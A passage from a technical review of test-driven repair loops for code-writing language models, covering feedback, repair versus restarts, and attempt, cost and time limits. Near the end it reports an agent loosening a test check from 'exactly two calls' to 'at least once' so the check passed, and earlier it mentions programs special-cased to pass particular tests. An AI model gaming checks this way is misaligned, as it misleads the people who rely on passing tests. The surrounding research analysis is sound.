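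Models fixed code less well when given static analysis reports or second-hand advice than when given no details, so extra text can mislead a model as well as help it. This is a reason to be cautious about designs like TGen, which passes a model's diagnosis to the coder.

In the Java part of the study, test output no longer worked better than the bare notice. GPT-4o-mini repaired 41 of 50 logic errors with test output and 43 with the bare notice, a difference well within chance. Lalonde and colleagues suspect that the testing tool, JUnit, gave too little detail. Their tests checked only whether a condition was true, so a failure showed neither the expected nor the actual value and gave the model little more information than the bare notice did.

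### Choosing what to send

The simplest improvement is therefore to write tests that print the input, the expected value and the actual value when they fail. However, these messages also give the model the answer for that input. In *Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy* (2026), a study of small models, some programs appeared to contain special cases written for particular tests.

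Feedback to the model should never include values from held-out tests, because the tests are then no longer held out. *Dr. Boot* (2025), a method for training models to repair code, gives the model the expected and actual outputs on MBPP. On a set of contest problems, it tells the model only that the outputs don't match, because the example tests overlapped with the hidden ones.

Whether to send one failure or all of them is mostly a matter of practice so far. LLMLOOP sends every failing test, while Zhang and Kothari's loop sends one. In the median example, both tests crash on the same missing name, so a second report would add nothing. A second report can help when the code returns a wrong answer. Another even-length list, such as 1, 2, 3, 10, would have ruled out averaging the whole list. It therefore makes sense to send one report for a crash and several for wrong answers. The *AGENTS.md*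 file for ex-unit-json, a testing tool for the language Elixir, tells agents to list all failures on the first run, then rerun the failed tests and show only the first that still fails.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* recommends printing at most a few lines of test output and saving the rest to a file that the agent can search. Each error in the file should have the word ERROR and the reason on the same line, so that a simple text search finds both. The advice comes from an early 2026 project in which sixteen copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler. Some testing tools now shorten their output automatically. Bun's *Test runner* has a mode for coding agents that hides passing tests but still shows failures and totals, and Vitest switches to a minimal report when it detects an agent.

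Cutting a log by length alone risks removing the details of the failures. A code comment on docs.rs, a documentation site for Rust, describes this problem with long Bun test reports. The failures appear between the header and the summary, so if software removes the middle of the report, the agent may see how many tests failed but no details of any of them.

The evidence that long logs harm repair is weaker than the advice suggests. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with a context window of about 65,000 tokens, OpenCode fixed 14 of 100 bugs when told to run tests only once, and 6 of 100 with no limit. Lin and colleagues think test output crowded out the code. But OpenCode ignored the limit, completing about 12 test runs per bug when given the limit and 9.5 when not, so the amount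 of output can't easily explain the difference.

Their study gives a better argument for filtering by content. In the tasks that Claude Code solved, it ran 164 tests or scripts before its first edit, and only 80 of those runs produced anything that could help locate the bug, such as a file path or line number. The output of the other runs included missing-module errors, database errors and messages that all tests had passed. A loop should catch a missing module itself, because a model that receives it as an ordinary test failure may start changing correct code.

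The last choice is how much history to keep. Arimbur's loop, like TGen, keeps only the latest round, so a model can return to a fix that has already failed. Zhang and Kothari's loop sends every earlier program and message, but DeepSeek-R1 still wrote ten slow programs in a row. When Carlini's agents were stuck on a bug, they often kept a running document of failed approaches and remaining tasks. Such a document is much shorter than a full history, and the agent can still check it before trying the same fix again.

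## Is it better to repair failed code or start again?

A language model's output is partly random, so a model can fail a problem once and solve it on the next try with no new information. Suppose a model writes a correct program for some problem 40% of the time. Five independent tries then have a 92% chance of producing at least one correct program (1 − 0.6⁵). A repair loop that succeeded 80% of the time within five attempts would therefore be worse than five fresh starts, even though it would be much better than a single try. A fair test compares repair with fresh starts using the same amount of compute. TGen's figures, for example, don't include this comparison.

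### The first equal-budget comparison

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) first compared repair with starting again when both methods had the same maximum number of programs. They had a model write several independent programs for each problem, then explain each failure and repair the program. They compared ten initial programs with one repair each, which makes up to 20 programs, against 20 fresh starts. They tested Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and on 300 problems from APPS, a collection of contest and interview exercises.

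Repair gave small gains over starting again, and sometimes none. With GPT-4 on APPS, generating ten programs and one repair of each solved 1.05 times as many problems as 20 fresh starts. Generating two programs and ten repairs of each solved 0.97 times as many as 22 fresh starts. Olausson and colleagues concluded that a varied set of first programs matters more than extensive repair, because a varied set is more likely to include one that is nearly right. The overall trends were the same when they counted tokens instead of programs.

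"Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?" tested whether the weak point was the model's diagnosis of its own mistakes. Sixteen people explained what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, and GPT-4 wrote repairs from those explanations. The repairs passed 52.6% of the time, against 33.3% with GPT-4's own explanations. Of GPT-4's 80 explanations, 32 were plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 that people wrote.

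### A placebo for the error message

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the parts of a repair prompt in the way a drug trial separates a drug from a placebo. The July 2026 experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on MBPP+, the EvalPlus version of MBPP, which has 378 tasks. Each model made one attempt at every task and up to eight retries at the ones it failed. There were four kinds of retry:

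- A fresh start repeated the original prompt.
- A placebo added the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect.
- Real feedback added the failed program, a failing input, and the expected and actual values.
- Reflection gave the same feedback and asked the model to diagnose the failure in prose first.

The table shows the share of tasks solved after up to eight retries, with the number of output tokens in brackets.

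| Retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Fresh start | 74.9% (63,000) | 77.8% (76,000) | 82.0% (49,000) |
| Placebo | 68.8% (90,000) | 70.9% (89,000) | 80.2% (59,000) |
| Real feedback | 68.8% (129,000) | 73.5% (84,000) | 81.0% (55,000) |
| Reflection | 68.8% (345,000) | 74.3% (284,000) | 82.8% (122,000) |

With real feedback, the 1.5B model scored 12.2 points higher than on its first attempt but 6.1 points lower than with fresh starts. At 7B the methods were nearly tied, and reflection's 0.8-point lead was not statistically significant. Real feedback did not do significantly better than the placebo at any model size. Chen and colleagues had found that a bare notice produced much of the gain from feedback, and Verma's result suggests that some of that gain came simply from trying again.

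Fresh starts also used the fewest output tokens at every model size. The paper's headline figure, a 2.5- to 5.5-fold saving, compares them with reflection. Compared with ordinary feedback, they saved about half the output tokens at 1.5B and only around 10% for the two larger models. These figures exclude input tokens, which would add more to repair's token total because its prompts are longer.

### Anchoring

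Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, in which a model that sees its failed program tends to edit it lightly instead of reconsidering the approach. Verma scored each program's similarity to the previous one by the text sequences they shared, with 1 meaning identical. Showing the model its old program raised the average score by 0.30 to 0.38. Between 33% and 68% of those retries were near-copies, scoring above 0.95, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh starts.

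A near-copy of the failed code can be a good repair. The median example needed only one new line to add the missing import, so the right fix would have scored very high on similarity. As further evidence, Verma reports that reflection produced the least similar programs of the three methods that showed the old code, and scored best at 3B and 7B. The three methods tied exactly at 1.5B, so similarity doesn't explain the scores at that size.

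Alternatively, extra code in the prompt may distract small models. Verma checked this by adding two solved examples from other tasks, which made no significant difference. However, the scores without examples match the models' first-attempt scores, so the check apparently covered only first attempts, not retries.

Two replications supported the main result. The original models were compressed to fit on a home graphics card, but an uncompressed 1.5B model scored 6.3 points lower with feedback, almost the same loss as with compression. In DeepSeek-Coder, a different model family, the 1.3B model scored 11.4 points lower with real feedback than with fresh starts, and the 6.7B model scored 2.9 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant.

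Across the six model versions, the placebo's disadvantage shrank as first-attempt scores rose, with a correlation of 0.96. Verma takes this to mean that anchoring does less harm when the first program is better. But the weakest model, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, also failed about twice as many tasks as most of the others, so retries could do harm on more tasks. As a share of failed tasks, its loss was about 17%, the same as for the 3B Qwen model, while the 7B model's loss was much smaller, at 6% to 7%. The evidence that stronger models lose less therefore comes mainly from the upper end of a narrow range.

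### Why other experiments favour repair

Arimbur compared five attempts with repair against five fresh starts on HumanEval, and repair did at least as well for every model except the smallest.

| Model | Repair | Fresh starts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Arimbur also reports that repair used fewer tokens with all four models, for example 102,000 against 223,000 with Qwen3 32B. That saving probably comes from how the tokens were counted. The fresh-start figure appears to cover all five programs for every problem, even when the first was correct, whereas the repair loop stopped once a program passed. The fresh-start total covers 820 programs, or about 270 tokens each. A fresh-start loop that also stopped once a program passed would have needed roughly 230 programs, or a little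 over 60,000 tokens, which is well below the 102,000 used by repair.

Model strength explains part of the difference in accuracy. Arimbur's 8B model and Verma's small models did better with fresh starts, while the larger models did as well or better with repair. However, the leads were only four problems for Llama 3.3 70B and six for Scout, from single runs. Strength also can't explain the whole difference, because Olausson and colleagues found that Code Llama 13B, a weak model, gained up to 10% from repair on HumanEval.

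The two experiments also used different temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely next token. Arimbur ran repair at zero and fresh starts at 0.8, and acknowledges that this mixes the effect of temperature with the effect of the method. It isn't obvious which method this favours. A zero temperature often gives a better first program, but if a repair returns the same program and the same error, the next prompt is identical and the loop is stuck. Verma's comparison is cleaner because it used 0.8 for every retry. Fresh starts require some randomness. When Verma tried them at zero, the model returned the same program each time.

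Scoring may matter as well. Neither Arimbur nor Verma used held-out tests, so feedback could reveal answers that counted towards the final score. This gives repair an advantage, and Verma's result is more convincing because feedback lost anyway. The advantage was probably larger in Arimbur's experiment, because the original HumanEval has far fewer tests than an EvalPlus suite, so a program that handles only a few special cases is more likely to pass. Nobody has rerun Arimbur's comparison with equal temperatures and held-out tests, which would show how much of repair's lead remains.

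Guided retries did much better than fresh starts in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), which tested models that write programs to control robots rather than ordinary software. Within five retries, guidance chosen to suit the type of failure recovered 85.3% of 252 failures, compared with 68.3% for fresh starts. The lead remained about 15 points when both methods had the same token budget. Guidance meant for a different type of failure recovered 86.1%, so, as in Verma's experiment, matching the message to the actual error had no detectable benefit. But here, retrying with general advice worked much better than retrying without any.

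### When to abandon a program

A loop doesn't have to choose one method for the whole run. It can repair a program a few times and then start again, and Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, propose a formula for when to switch. They model the effectiveness of repair as an exponential decay:

```
E(t) = E0 × e^(−λt)
```

Here t is the number of repairs so far, E0 is the share of problems solved at the first attempt, and λ is the rate at which repair loses its effect. The formula for the restart point follows from this. If the loop should start again once effectiveness has fallen by θ per cent, then:

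```
t = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ, rounded up
```

For Llama 3.1 8B, λ was 1.11. A 50% drop takes 0.62 repairs and an 80% drop takes 1.44, so the loop should start again after one repair if the threshold is 50% and after two if it is 80%. For Qwen2.5-Coder, with a λ of 0.46, the limits are two and four repairs.

Adnan and Kuhn tried to fit the curve to results from 18 models on HumanEval. The fit was excellent for 13, good for one and poor for three, including GPT-4. They couldn't fit a curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it solved everything too quickly. They then tried restarts with nine models, keeping the total at six attempts.

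| Model | λ | Restart after (50% / 80% drop) | Repair only | Restart at 50% | Restart at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 0.93 | 1 / 2 | 66.5% | 72.0% | 70.1% |
| Codestral 22B | 0.34 | 3 / 5 | 89.0% | 88.4% | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 0.97 | 1 / 2 | 84.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Devstral 24B | 0.64 | 2 / 3 | 94.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 0.95 | 1 / 2 | 82.3% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
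| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.11 | 1 / 2 | 72.6% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Instruct | 0.53 | 2 / 4 | 54.3% | 62.8% | 57.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.77 | 1 / 3 | 93.3% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.46 | 2 / 4 | 94.2% | 95.1% | 94.5% |

Restarting helped in 16 of the 18 comparisons and did worse by a single problem in each of the other two. The largest gain was for Llama 3.1 8B, which fits Arimbur's finding that this model does better with fresh starts.

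The decay curve alone doesn't show that models get stuck, because later repairs face harder problems, as they did in TGen. But harder problems can't explain why success rates jumped again after the restarts. The experiment didn't test restarting after every failure, which might have done better still, since the earlier restart beat the later one for six of the nine models. It shows that restarting at some point usually beats spending all five repairs on the same program, but not that the formula finds the best moment to restart.

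### Letting the results decide

A fixed restart point treats a program that passes nine tests out of ten like one that passes none. Tang, Hu and colleagues, in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, presented in 2024, use the test results to decide what to do next. Their method, REx, keeps every program the model has written and gives each a random score before every model call. The program with the highest score goes back to the model for repair. The scores come from a beta distribution, a family of probability curves between 0 and 1:

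```
score ~ Beta(1 + C × h, 1 + C × (1 − h) + N)
```

In this formula, h is the fraction of tests the program passes, N is the number of failed attempts to repair it so far, and C controls how much the pass rate matters. The process starts with an empty program, and "repairing" that program means writing a new one from scratch. For the empty program, both terms containing C are set to zero.

Suppose C is 20. A program that passes 80% of the tests has an average score of 0.77, and one that passes 40% has an average of 0.41. After 20 failed repairs, the better program's average falls to about 0.40, so the weaker one is about as likely to be chosen next. The empty program starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.2 after three unsuccessful fresh starts. Because the scores are random, any program can still be chosen again. This method is called Thompson sampling, and it chooses each option in proportion to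 the chance that it is the best.

With GPT-4, REx needed about half as many model calls as the best competing method on the hardest APPS problems, but it saved no calls on the introductory ones. On ARC visual reasoning puzzles, the other methods needed 1.1 to 1.6 times as many calls as REx. REx solved only modestly more problems in total, even with up to 300 calls per problem. Tang and colleagues found that the best number of initial programs varied between sets of problems, and that a smaller number often worked better on APPS, contrary to Olausson and colleagues' advice. REx doesn't require choosing that number in advance.

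The pass rate is a crude guide, because one small error can cause as many test failures as several serious ones. Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Make Every Expansion Count*, trained a model of 0.6 billion parameters to predict, from the test output and a proposed edit, how many more repairs would be needed. On programs by Qwen3-Coder-30B, their system found a fix after 11.5 new programs on average, compared with 14.6 for the best rival and 16.5 for a random choice. With eleven other models, the advantage nearly disappeared. The system solved 84.8% of problems within 16 new programs, compared with 83.8% for REx. It only chooses between repairs and never starts again, so it recovers less easily than REx from a hopeless first program.

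A model may already balance repair and exploration without such a scheduler. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) argues that ordinary repair approximates Thompson sampling, because models learn from software histories in which failed attempts precede a working solution. Its indirect evidence is that programs stayed diverse from round to round. The near-copies in Verma's experiment suggest that small models, at least, don't balance repair and exploration on their own.

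### What an agent should keep

A coding agent loses more by starting again on a large project. Before its first edit, the agent may have taken dozens of steps to find the relevant files and reproduce the bug, and a fresh start discards that work along with the bad code. Research on agents therefore focuses on which parts of a failed run to keep. None of it makes Verma's strict comparison using a leading model.

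*WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) gives rough evidence on whether an agent should keep the same conversation when it retries a failed task. The study ran agents on Web-Bench, a set of 50 web projects with 20 tasks each, and allowed a second attempt at each failed task. OpenHands, an open-source agent platform, continued the same conversation and added the test errors, with a prompt that told the model not to change its overall approach. Its share of tasks solved rose from 25.0% after one attempt to 44.5% after two with GLM-5, and from 18.0% to 26.6% with MiniMax M2.7. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 opened a new conversation for the retry, and its share rose from 13.4% to 21.5%.

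Claude Code's relative improvement lies between the other two, so these results don't favour either method. The models and tools also differed. An agent that fails a task twice must skip the rest of the project, so one early success can let it attempt many later tasks. Yang and colleagues estimate that chance alone can move the totals by about six points. A new conversation isn't always a fresh start either, since the agent may still find its failed code in the project's files.

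*PAUSE* (2026) offers a more controlled comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from open-source software. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a new plan for each of 223 failed OpenHands runs. One version returned the agent to the point just before its first edit to the source code and kept everything it had read. The other gave the same plan to a new agent with the original files and a full budget. The resumed agent fixed 79 of the bugs, and the new agent fixed 81. Over all 500 tasks, the success rates were 58.2% with resuming and 58.6% with restarting, but resuming used 33% fewer tokens from the coding model, Qwen3-coder. Resuming dropped the faulty edits, so the model didn't see its failed code and this wasn't a test of repair in the usual sense.

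On the same benchmark, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* that failed edits can be useful too. They trained a small model to monitor an agent and stop runs that seemed likely to fail. A new run then began with an empty conversation, and the agent could inspect, apply or ignore the old edits. These were not applied by default, and the prompt described them as unverified. With Qwen3.6-27B, restarting with access to the old edits raised the success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting without them raised it only to 66.8%.

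The plain restart did poorly partly because the monitor was set to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. A loop with a test gate would avoid this because it can wait for a test to fail. Wang and colleagues passed on the edits instead of a written summary because, in their experience, long summaries led the new run back to the old reasoning. They report this as an observation and, unlike Verma, give no measurement. Their design starts a new conversation, saves the old changes as a patch, and lets the agent decide whether to use them. It is still sensible to try when a failed attempt contains a lot of work.

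## How many attempts are worth allowing?

A loop needs a limit on attempts, whether it repairs its last program or starts again, because for some tasks no attempt will ever pass the tests. The right limit depends on the chance that the next attempt succeeds, what that attempt costs and what a working program is worth. Many published tools allow three or five repairs, with no stated reason for the number.

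### Ten repairs with existing tools

In July 2026, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues tested that habit in *Is Three the Magic Number?*. They let four existing tools and a simple baseline make up to ten repairs per task, and recorded the share of tasks completed after each repair. INTERVENOR writes programs for HumanEval, and OpenCodeInterpreter writes them for MBPP. LDB translates functions from one programming language to another. CASCADE writes tests, as does the baseline, which imitates a person pasting errors into a chat. OpenCodeInterpreter ran in two versions, one that received the tests in its first prompt and one that received only the test output after a failure. Every tool ran with three low-cost models: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-4o-mini.

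The table gives the average increase in completed tasks at each repair, as a percentage of the number completed one step earlier.

| Repair | Baseline | INTERVENOR | CASCADE | OpenCodeInterpreter, tests shown | OpenCodeInterpreter, tests not shown | LDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266.7 | 6.7 | 14.3 | 4.6 | 871.4 | 31.7 |
| 2 | 92.2 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
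| 4 | 12.7 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The gains are relative, so a rise from 10% to 20% of tasks counts as 100%, and the huge first entries mean that few tasks passed at the start. Without the tests in the prompt, OpenCodeInterpreter solved very few tasks on its first try, and one repair increased that number almost tenfold. MBPP descriptions are often vague, so the first failure report probably gave the models information that the other version's prompt already included. After that, the two versions followed similar curves.

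Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the first three or four repairs (four or five attempts, counting the first program) bring most of the achievable gain, and that almost none remains shortly after the fifth to seventh repair. Compounding the averages in the table gives a rough estimate of how much of the gain from ten repairs a limit of three would keep. The share is over 90% for four of the six columns, about 77% for the baseline and about 67% for INTERVENOR, so a limit of three would be a little low for the last two.

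The shape of the curve depended more on the tool than on the model. In LDB, Qwen started near 30% and Gemma near 85%, yet both levelled off at about the same point. An attempt limit that suits one tool may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same model.

The researchers did not repeat every run, so the late gains of a fraction of a per cent may be noise. They tested no frontier models, which might need fewer repairs. They used automatic checks to determine completion, so incorrect code that passed could count as a success. Every extra attempt was a repair, so the results show where the gains from repair level off, but not whether a fresh start at that point would have solved more tasks.

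### The chance that the next attempt works

The percentages in that table compare each gain with the tasks already solved, but a loop deciding whether to continue has a task that is still failing. It needs the chance that the next attempt succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. If S(n) is the percentage of tasks solved within n attempts, that chance is:

```
chance(n) = (S(n) − S(n−1)) / (100 − S(n−1))
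```

In Arimbur's repair experiment, for example, Llama 3.3 70B solved 67.7% of the 257 MBPP problems on its first attempt, 86.4% within two attempts, 89.5% within three, 89.9% within four and 90.7% within five. The second attempt solved 58% of the problems the first had missed (18.7 of 32.3 percentage points). The table shows these results as numbers of problems.

| Attempt | Problems still failing before it | Solved by it | Chance | Attempts made per problem solved |
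|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 257 | 174 | 68% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 83 | 48 | 58% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 35 | 8 | 23% | 4.4 |
| 4 | 27 | 1 | 4% | 27 |
| 5 | 26 | 2 | 8% | 13 |

The rise from 4% to 8% is the difference between one solved problem and two, so it doesn't mean the model recovered. The fourth and fifth attempts together solved 3 problems in 53 tries.

The same calculation for all seven of Arimbur's models on HumanEval gives a more gradual decline. Together, the models failed 229 first attempts. The second attempt solved 34% of those, the third solved 14% of what remained, the fourth 12% and the fifth 4%.

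On harder problems, even the first repair is unlikely to succeed. Arimbur also gave four of the models 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest exercises. With up to four repairs per problem, the models fixed only 14 of 188 failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 8 of the 14, having failed every problem at first, partly because of the strict input and output format.

### When another attempt pays

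Let p be the chance that the next attempt succeeds, V the value of a working program and c the cost of the attempt. On average, the attempt is worth p × V, so the loop should continue as long as:

```
p × V > c,   or equivalently   p > c / V
```

Even when the curve is flat, another attempt can be worthwhile if it is cheap relative to the value of a working function. Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents and a working function saves a dollar of someone's time. An attempt then breaks even at a 10% chance of success, so the Llama loop in the table should stop after its third attempt. If the function saves five dollars, the break-even chance falls to 2% and all five attempts are worthwhile.

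The limit on attempts should account for the model's fee, the test runs, and the time a person spends waiting. If the loop sends the whole history with each attempt, later attempts cost more than early ones.

The value of a pass should account for false passes, in which a program passes the supplied tests but is still wrong. On TGen's CodeChef problems, the site's judge accepted fewer than half of the programs that passed the supplied tests after repair. If a false pass is worth nothing, this more than doubles the chance of passing that another attempt needs to break even. If a false pass does damage, the required chance is higher still.

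A working program can also be much more valuable when other work depends on it. In *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents built a web service and then handled up to 100 change requests in a row. A run ended at the first request whose tests still failed after any allowed retries. With the OpenCode agent and no retries, the open model GLM-5 passed an average of 4.5 rounds of tests. With two retries per request, it passed 57. If every request were equally hard, those averages would correspond to passing about 82% of requests without retries and nearly 99% with them. With up to ten retries allowed, the stronger models improved sharply over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

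Those retries were valuable because the agent received detailed error messages. When GLM-5 received only a notice that something had failed, it completed only 10.7 rounds with the same two retries. A loop with poor feedback has a lower p at every attempt, so it reaches the break-even point sooner.

The rule is based only on the next attempt. That works if the chance of success keeps falling, but it can stop a loop too early if changing the method would raise it again. Before giving up, it makes sense to estimate p separately for a fresh start and perhaps for a stronger model, which will also have a different c.

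The rule also assumes that a failed test means the program is wrong. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, give a version for unreliable checks. Let b be the probability that the current program is already correct, α the chance that a repair fixes a wrong program, and β the chance that it breaks a correct one. The expected gain from one more repair is:

```
gain = (1 − b) × α − b × β
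```

The gain reaches zero when b equals α / (α + β). For example, if a repair fixes 20% of wrong programs but breaks 60% of correct ones, another repair does more harm than good on average when the chance that the program is right and the test is wrong exceeds 25%. With perfect tests, b is zero after a failure, so the gain is α, the p of the simpler rule.

In one deliberately difficult setting with school mathematics problems, the rule produced 60.6 percentage points more correct answers than always doing five rounds of repair, and it averaged only 0.72 repairs. The experiments were mostly on mathematics, with a checker that could give different verdicts on the same answer. An ordinary test suite gives the same verdict every time, so running it again doesn't help estimate b. For code, the formula is most useful when tests fail intermittently or there is another reason to doubt them.

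### Why the chance falls

The chance that another attempt succeeds would fall even if the model never got worse at any single task, because the easy tasks tend to be solved first. For example, suppose the model has a 60% chance per attempt of solving each of 50 easy tasks and a 5% chance of solving each of 50 hard ones. The first attempt solves about 33% of the tasks. The second solves 21% of those left, the third 13%, the fourth 9% and the fifth 7%. By then, almost all the remaining tasks are hard ones.

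Real problem sets include tasks like these among their hardest. HumanEval has several problems that none of Arimbur's seven models solved, although each model had five attempts.

The model's behaviour also contributes. Verma's small models often returned near-copies of a failed program, and the jump in success after Adnan and Kuhn's restarts suggests their models had been stuck too.

The best response to reaching the attempt limit depends on why the attempts failed. If the task is too hard for the model, further repairs and fresh starts will mostly fail too. If the model is stuck, a fresh start may work where another repair would not. It is hard to tell these cases apart from a single run, but there is better reason to stop once both repair and a fresh start have failed.

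### Attempts, steps, tokens, money and time

An attempt limit controls the resource use of a bare loop well. It works poorly for a coding agent, which may take hundreds of steps in one attempt or never produce a program to test. A step limit stops such an agent, but one step might read a short file and another might run a test suite for twenty minutes.

Tokens measure the model's work more closely if the count includes input, because an agent typically resends the growing conversation to the model at every step. Sobal and colleagues report that one set of 20 runs with GLM-5 used 4.5 billion input tokens and 7.5 million output tokens, a ratio of 600 to 1. A limit on output tokens alone would have missed nearly all of that token usage.

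The cost of the same number of tokens also varies widely by model. At the prices the researchers list, that set of runs costs about $2,700 with GLM-5, $13,600 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $22,700 with GPT-5.5.

Token counts may not be comparable between agents. *TESTEVO-BENCH* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2026) measured agents that wrote and updated tests for Java projects. On the tasks that called for new tests, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 8,600 tokens and $0.88 per task, while Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 90,000 tokens and $0.33. The Claude figures work out to about $100 per million tokens, several times the $30 that StaminaBench lists for GPT-5.5's output, so the Claude count probably leaves out some of the input.

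A spending limit avoids that problem and matches the c in the stopping rule. However, the price of a call is usually available only after the call has finished, so the last call can go over the limit, as sometimes happened in TestEvo-Bench. A time limit also covers slow tests and the wait for a result, but its effect depends on how fast the machine and the model provider are that day.

A loop can use several of these limits at once to prevent different problems. A low attempt limit stops it from repeating a method that isn't working, while a more generous limit on money or time stops an agent that goes off task during a single attempt.

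### What tight limits cut off

TestEvo-Bench also gives an idea of how many solutions a low spending limit can rule out. It gave agents a target budget of $3 per task, then recalculated the results as if the limit had been $1 or $0.50, counting every task that had cost more as a failure. The table shows the share of required tests that the agents got right.

| Agent and model | New tests, $3 | $1 | $0.50 | Updated tests, $3 | $1 | $0.50 |
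|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.6% | 44.2% | 21.6% | 86.1% | 54.8% | 14.4% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 69.8% | 59.3% | 86.6% | 85.8% | 62.9% |
| SWE-Agent, Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.5% | 18.8% | 3.0% | 73.2% | 18.1% | 1.1% |
| SWE-Agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.5% | 59.1% | 49.4% | 86.0% | 79.9% | 58.3% |

With a $3 limit, Claude Code and Gemini CLI were almost level. With a $1 limit, Claude Code lost more than a third of its successes, while Gemini CLI lost hardly any. The two agents built on Opus spent more per task, so they hit the same limit much more often. A comparison of agents under one tight limit can therefore reflect their prices more than their ability.

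The drop probably overstates the effect of a real limit, because the agents had $3 to spend and no reason to economise. Some may also have had a correct test before they passed the lower limit and spent the remaining money checking it, but the recalculation counts those tasks as failures too.

*Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) tested different time limits. In each of its 165 tasks, an agent had to write mocks, which stand in for something like a database or a payment service during a test, along with their responses and the checks on how the program called them. Three agents, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, all used DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table gives their average results.

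| Time limit | Java tests passing | Python tests passing | Model rounds, Java | Model rounds, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 10.5% | 5.5% | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| 300 seconds | 81.0% | 86.0% | 18.4 | 13.8 |
| 600 seconds | 92.4% | 91.4% | 19.5 | 15.5 |

At 60 seconds, most agents had no time to write, run and fix their code. Even at 300 seconds, the remaining failures were mostly timeouts. When an agent delivered code, it nearly always compiled and passed.

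Doubling the time limit from 300 to 600 seconds raised the Java pass rate by 11 points but added only about one model round per task. Most runs finish before the limit, so only those that would have been cut off use the extra time. The same applies to attempts, so raising the Llama loop's limit from three to five would increase the average number made per problem only from 1.46 to 1.67.

The extra time didn't improve the mocks. Ning and colleagues compared them with reference versions, and the match stayed about the same or got slightly worse between 300 and 600 seconds. In one task, the reference test required exactly two calls to a function. Claude Code wrote a check for one call, which failed, and then changed it to "at least once", which passed. The new check would also pass if the code made an unwanted third call.

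Both studies had agents write tests, whereas a test-driven loop usually has them write code for tests that already exist, so the exact dollar amounts and times don't apply. The overhead still does, because an agent writing code must also read the project, compile it and run the suite before it has a result. An agent with a limit below that overhead will fail almost every task, however good the model is. The loosened check applies less directly, because an agent can't weaken supplied tests that it can't edit. It can still write code that handles only the tested cases.

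A sensible way to set a money or time limit is to run a sample of tasks with a generous limit, record how much each successful run used, and choose a limit above nearly all of those amounts. The same records show which attempt succeeded in each successful run, and the next-attempt calculation requires no other data.

### Stopping when nothing improves

A fixed limit treats every task alike, but the test results can show that a particular run has stalled. The simplest sign is that the same failure repeats, which TGen uses as one of its two limits. Before comparing failures, the loop should remove details from the test report such as running times and memory addresses, which can change even when the failure doesn't.

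A stall is harder to detect when repairs alternate between two failures. For example, one repair might fix the test for empty lists but break the test for negative numbers, and the next might do the reverse. Comparing only the last two reports won't reveal the repetition, because each report differs from the one before. The loop has to store the set of failing tests from every attempt and check whether any set recurs. If one does, the feedback should include both tests, because the current failure alone doesn't show that the last fix caused it.

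The number of failing tests is a broader measure. *Post-SQLFix* (2026), a system for repairing database queries written by language models, accepts a repair only if it reduces the number of rule violations. It also limits how many rejected repairs it allows for each version of the query, so a query with four violations and a limit of three tries per version needs at most 4 × 3 = 12 model calls. These rules guarantee that the system stops, but not that it succeeds. If it runs out of tries, it returns the last version it accepted.

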